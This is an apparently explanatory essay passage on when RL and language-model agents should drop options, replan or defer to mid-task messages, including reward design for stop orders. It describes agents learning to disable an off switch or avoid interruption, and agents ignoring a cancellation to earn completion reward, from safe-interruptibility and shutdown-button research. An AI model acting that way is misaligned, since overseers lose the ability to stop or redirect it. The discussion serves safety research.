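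In the basic version, the agent chooses again at every step, so it never commits to a course of action. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) added options, which are behaviors that last for several steps. An option has a set of situations in which the agent may start it, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule for when it ends. For example, an agent can start "open the door" only where there is a door. It then reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and the option ends when the door is open. For the record-moving agent, "load a batch" could be an option that ends after the fiftieth record.

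### The interruption theorem

An agent that always finishes its options defers every change of plan until the current option ends. Sutton and colleagues worked out what it gains by stopping early. Let $Q(s,o)$ be the total reward the agent expects if it continues option $o$ from situation $s$, and let $V(s)$ be what it expects if it chooses an option afresh there. The agent drops its option whenever

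$$Q(s,o) < V(s)$$

The interruption theorem states that, from every situation, an agent following this rule has an expected reward at least as high as one that always finishes. Its expected reward is strictly higher wherever the rule has some chance of making it stop early.

To see why, suppose the agent drops an option once and then goes back to always finishing. Its expected reward is higher than if it had finished that option too. The same argument applies at every later point where the agent would stop under the rule.

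In one example, an agent crosses an open space using seven options, each heading straight for a different landmark. It needs 600 steps if it must reach each landmark on its route, but only 474 if it can drop an option early and cut the corners. The best possible route takes 425. Sutton and colleagues say this improvement takes almost no extra computation, because the agent only has to compare values it has already worked out.

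The theorem depends on those values being right. If half a batch takes 15 minutes to sort out, an accurate $V(s)$ includes those 15 minutes, so applying the theorem doesn't mean ignoring such damage. But $V(s)$ leaves out the time the agent spends choosing a new option. After the message about dates, the agent's old estimate of the value of loading records is also wrong, and using it in the comparison can lead the agent to carry on when it should stop.

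### Charging for each switch

Suppose that continuing is worth 10 and that each switch costs 3, which the values leave out. The agent should then switch only if choosing afresh is worth more than 13:

| Value of choosing afresh | If switching is free | If switching costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Continue | Continue |
| 12 | Switch | Continue |
| 14 | Switch | Switch |

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, built such a cost into training. Their agents learn their own options, including when each one ends. Without a cost, the options shrink until each lasts a single step, and the agent is back to choosing all the time. Harb and colleagues therefore subtract a deliberation cost, $\eta$, from the reward whenever the agent ends an option. Training then makes the agent less likely to end an option unless

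$$V(s) - Q(s,o) > \eta$$

This margin is a threshold like Cariani's, but it applies to overall value. An agent that keeps each option for ten steps incurs about a tenth as much penalty per step as one that switches at every step. Harb and colleagues note that the margin can also allow for errors in the agent's estimates, which is a reason to have one even when thinking uses no time or compute.

They tested the method on Atari video games. In Amidar, a maze game, agents trained with the cost mostly ended their options at intersections, where they had to choose a path. The table gives final scores for agents that consider only the immediate cost of a switch.

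| Deliberation cost | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

A moderate penalty for switching helped in all four games, and a larger one helped less. When the agent also considered the penalties for later switches, the results were much more erratic, including a score of zero on Hero at one setting.

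A fixed cost has to suit the size of the rewards, and it stays the same after the world changes. In 2025, Leal and colleagues proposed a cost that is high for short options and falls toward zero for long ones. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, object that an option isn't good just because it has lasted a long time. They set the cost to the current option's lead over its best rival:

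$$C(s,o) = \max\{0,\; Q(s,o) - \max_{o' \neq o} Q(s,o')\}$$

The penalty for ending an option is how much more it is worth than the best alternative, or zero if the alternative is worth more. If the current option is worth 10 and the best alternative 6, the penalty is 4. If the alternative is worth 12, there is no penalty. An agent trained only to maximize its reward would set every penalty to zero, so Ammoura and colleagues train the penalty separately to match the formula.

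In a simple maze of four rooms, agents with Leal and colleagues' cost kept each option for 27 steps on average but took 69 steps to reach the goal. Agents with no cost reached it in 27 steps, and those with the new cost in 19. In a harder task, agents steered a ball around obstacles, and the researchers moved the goal after 250 episodes. Over the next ten episodes, agents with the new cost succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 18% for a fixed cost and 15% for the duration-based one. Results varied widely among the ten runs of each method.

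This is evidence about relearning, because the goal moved between episodes and nobody told the agent. It doesn't show how an agent would treat a mid-task message. Ammoura and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on accurate values, and that an outdated cost may persist for a while after a change. I suspect it would also offer little protection against false reports. A convincing false report would raise the estimated value of switching, and the cost of switching would disappear when the agent needed a reason to check the report.

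### Language models that choose when to replan

Some researchers have applied the idea to language models. At each step, the agent in *HiPER* (2026) writes "switch" or "keep", then its current subgoal, then an action. A single model produces all three, so training can adjust the decision to switch along with the choice of subgoal and action.

In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) trained a model to decide when to write a new plan. They first had an untrained agent plan at fixed intervals in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and in a search task. Planning at intermediate intervals worked better than planning at every step or never planning. Like Russell and Wefald, they weigh the benefits of thinking against its drawbacks, but they also count instability as a drawback, such as when an agent keeps switching back and forth between subgoals.

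For training, a large model played 1,024 games and planned every 2 to 12 steps, with the interval varying from game to game. A smaller model learned to imitate these games and then practiced by reinforcement learning. Its reward at each step was

$$R_{task} - d \cdot C_{tokens}$$

where $d$ is 1 if the model wrote a new plan and 0 if it kept the old one, and $C_{tokens}$ is a charge for the plan's length. The trained model learned to carry out its plans and replan when necessary, and it improved with less practice than a similar model that never planned. It could also follow plans written by people, which took it further than its own plans did. The game waits while the model thinks, though, so the model never learned what a delay costs.

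Other results suggest that constant replanning does harm. *When to Re-Plan* (2026) gives a language model internal subgoals and varies how long it keeps each one. The model's prediction error was 1.640 with no subgoals, 1.674 when it replaced them at every step, and 1.544 when it kept each for three steps. A slightly outdated subgoal still gave the model some direction. But the subgoals changed on a fixed schedule, and the model received no new information that made them wrong.

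### How STT-Agent-4B learned to adapt

*STT-Arena*, the benchmark in which circumstances change partway through a task, also trains a small model on tasks of the same kind. The model, Qwen-3-4B, scored 10.57% before training and was given 2,212 records of runs to imitate. Even successful runs contained bad habits, so another language model cleaned them in three stages by reordering, deleting or rewriting steps. The first stage favored finding out why something had failed over blindly trying again. The second required the agent to look at the current state before continuing, and the third required it to check the result before finishing.

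| Training | Score | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.57% | 7.63 |
| Imitating the original runs | 23.10% | 32.70 |
| Imitating the cleaned runs | 25.11% | 15.30 |
| Cleaned runs, then reinforcement learning | 27.17% | – |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. Cleaning the runs added only 2 points but halved the number of tool calls, which suggests that much of the removed material was pointless repetition. Reinforcement learning in changing environments added another 2 points. For solvable tasks, the reward was the share of checklist items that were true at the end. For impossible tasks, the model earned a reward only if it told the user that the task was impossible.

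The score on impossible tasks rose from 10% to 64%. These tasks make up 13% of the benchmark but account for about 43% of the total gain. Scores on solvable tasks also rose, by 10 to 11 points at each level of difficulty, so the model didn't simply learn to give up.

According to the body of the paper, STT-Agent-4B matches GLM-5.1 and beats many open models. The detailed results support this, but not the abstract's stronger claim that it "outperforms frontier LLMs". Eight of the 20 other models scored higher, including all five closed models, which scored 31–35%. The result is still impressive for a model of its size. However, the same process generated the training tasks and the benchmark, so some of the gain may not carry over to other kinds of change.

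### Two bad habits that training can teach

STT-Agent-4B's training tasks, like those in the benchmark, include only changes that break the original plan. An agent that trains only on such tasks never learns that some news doesn't matter. If every message in training is true and the reward depends only on adapting to it, checking messages only wastes time, so the agent learns to believe them all. Training on the cleaned runs taught the agent to look at the current state, which is a partial safeguard.

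Rewarding only completion has the opposite effect. Suppose the record-moving agent earns a point for each record it moves, and the company cancels the job with 360 of the 1,000 records left. The agent earns 640 points if it stops and 1,000 if it ignores the message. *When Users Change Their Mind* reports that capable web agents often keep acting on outdated assumptions after a user sends an update. This kind of training could produce that behavior, but the paper's test doesn't show what caused it.

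The earlier figures show how much time an agent could lose with each habit. The table gives the average number of minutes lost when a report about bad dates arrives with ten records left in the batch.

| What the agent does | 30% of reports true, every step reversible | 30% true, deletion ahead | 95% true, deletion ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes every report and stops at once | 15 | 15 | 15 |
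| Ignores reports and finishes the batch | 6 | 66 | 209 |
| Chooses the best response, including a perfect 2-minute check | 6 | 6.5 | 15 |

Mixing true and false reports in training isn't enough to teach an agent when to defer. If the agent can't tell reliable senders from unreliable ones, or see whether a deletion is coming, it can only learn one response for all of these cases.

### Learning from being interrupted

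Interruptions can also change what an agent prefers to do later. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. If the interrupted trips earn nothing, going outside is worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay in and sort, even though its designers wanted it to prefer carrying. Because interruptions reduce its reward, an agent could also learn to disable its off switch. Leaving the interrupted trips out of the training data is likely to introduce another bias.

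Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't stop it from learning how best to act without further interruptions. They treat an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's choices rather than as part of its environment. The override must sometimes fail early in training, because a robot that people always stopped at the door would never learn how valuable carrying boxes is.

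Whether an agent is safely interruptible depends on how it learns. Two standard algorithms estimate the value of an action from its reward $r$ plus the value of what comes next, discounted by $\gamma$:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{next})$$

Q-learning uses the best action available in the next situation, $s'$, even if the agent didn't take it, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually took, $a_{next}$. Suppose the best next action is worth 10, but half the time a person forces the agent to take one worth 0. Ignoring the discount, Q-learning values the next situation at 10. Sarsa values it at 5, so the agent learns to avoid it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if it uses the action the agent would have chosen without the override.

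The proofs for these two algorithms assume that the world is finite, that the agent can get from any situation to any other, and that it keeps exploring. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether methods that adjust the agent's policy directly can easily be made safe in this way. Developers commonly use such methods to train language-model agents, including STT-Agent-4B and Paglieri and colleagues' model.

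Safe interruptibility also doesn't fully meet a deferring agent's needs, because an agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to make stopping easy. It might load records in batches of 500 because that is slightly faster, even though a stop would then leave more to clean up. Orseau and Armstrong leave this problem for later work, giving the example of a robot that people switch off at two o'clock every night, which should arrange its tasks to minimize the harm from the interruption.

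### What the reward has to measure

The reward could be the negative of the minutes lost in the earlier examples. An agent that finishes the batch loses 20 minutes if the report is true and none if it is false. An agent that checks first loses 17 minutes if the report is true and 2 if it is false. Nobody has to label the right decision in each run, because the better decision loses fewer minutes on average. If 60% of reports are true, finishing and checking differ by only 1 minute on average, so the agent would need roughly 600 runs of each to learn with any confidence which is better. But choosing the worse option does little harm when the difference is this small.

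For this to work, the score has to include the damage that the agent's timing causes. *STT-Arena* bases its reward on the final state, so an agent can respond late and still get full marks if it fixes everything by the end. Froger and colleagues' scoring program for Gaia2, their simulated phone, comes closer. It checks every action that changes something, including its order and timing, and doesn't penalize reading. On 450 runs that people had labelled, it matched their labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model judging alone. It was also designed for use in training, but it compares the agent's actions with a reference list, so the designer must already know when the agent should act.

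Scoring must also continue until the billing software reads the dates, because the damage from forgetting the message appears only then. If scoring stops when the last record arrives, an agent that put the message aside and forgot it scores as well as one that came back to it.

Training should also penalize checks and new plans, because the task score may not reflect wasted ones. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) compares agents that work with a partner. In one setting, an agent that replanned only when the partner's behavior contradicted its beliefs did so twice per episode and scored 1,533. Agents that replanned on other signals did so 43 to 169 times per episode and scored between 1,480 and 1,510. With scores this close, training on the task score alone would do little to discourage the extra replanning. The penalty must be small compared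 with the harm a check can prevent, or the agent will learn to skip checks before deletions.

When a message tries to change the goal, the reward should follow the new goal only if the sender had the authority to change it, so training needs forged orders as well as real ones. Genuine stop orders need particular care because an agent that stops usually loses the reward for the rest of the task. One remedy is to give the agent the reward it would have expected without the stop, minus a penalty for any harm it does while winding down. This resembles Soares and colleagues' correction for the shutdown button and has the same weakness. It gives the agent no reason to keep the button working, so the agent would need a separate reward for doing that.
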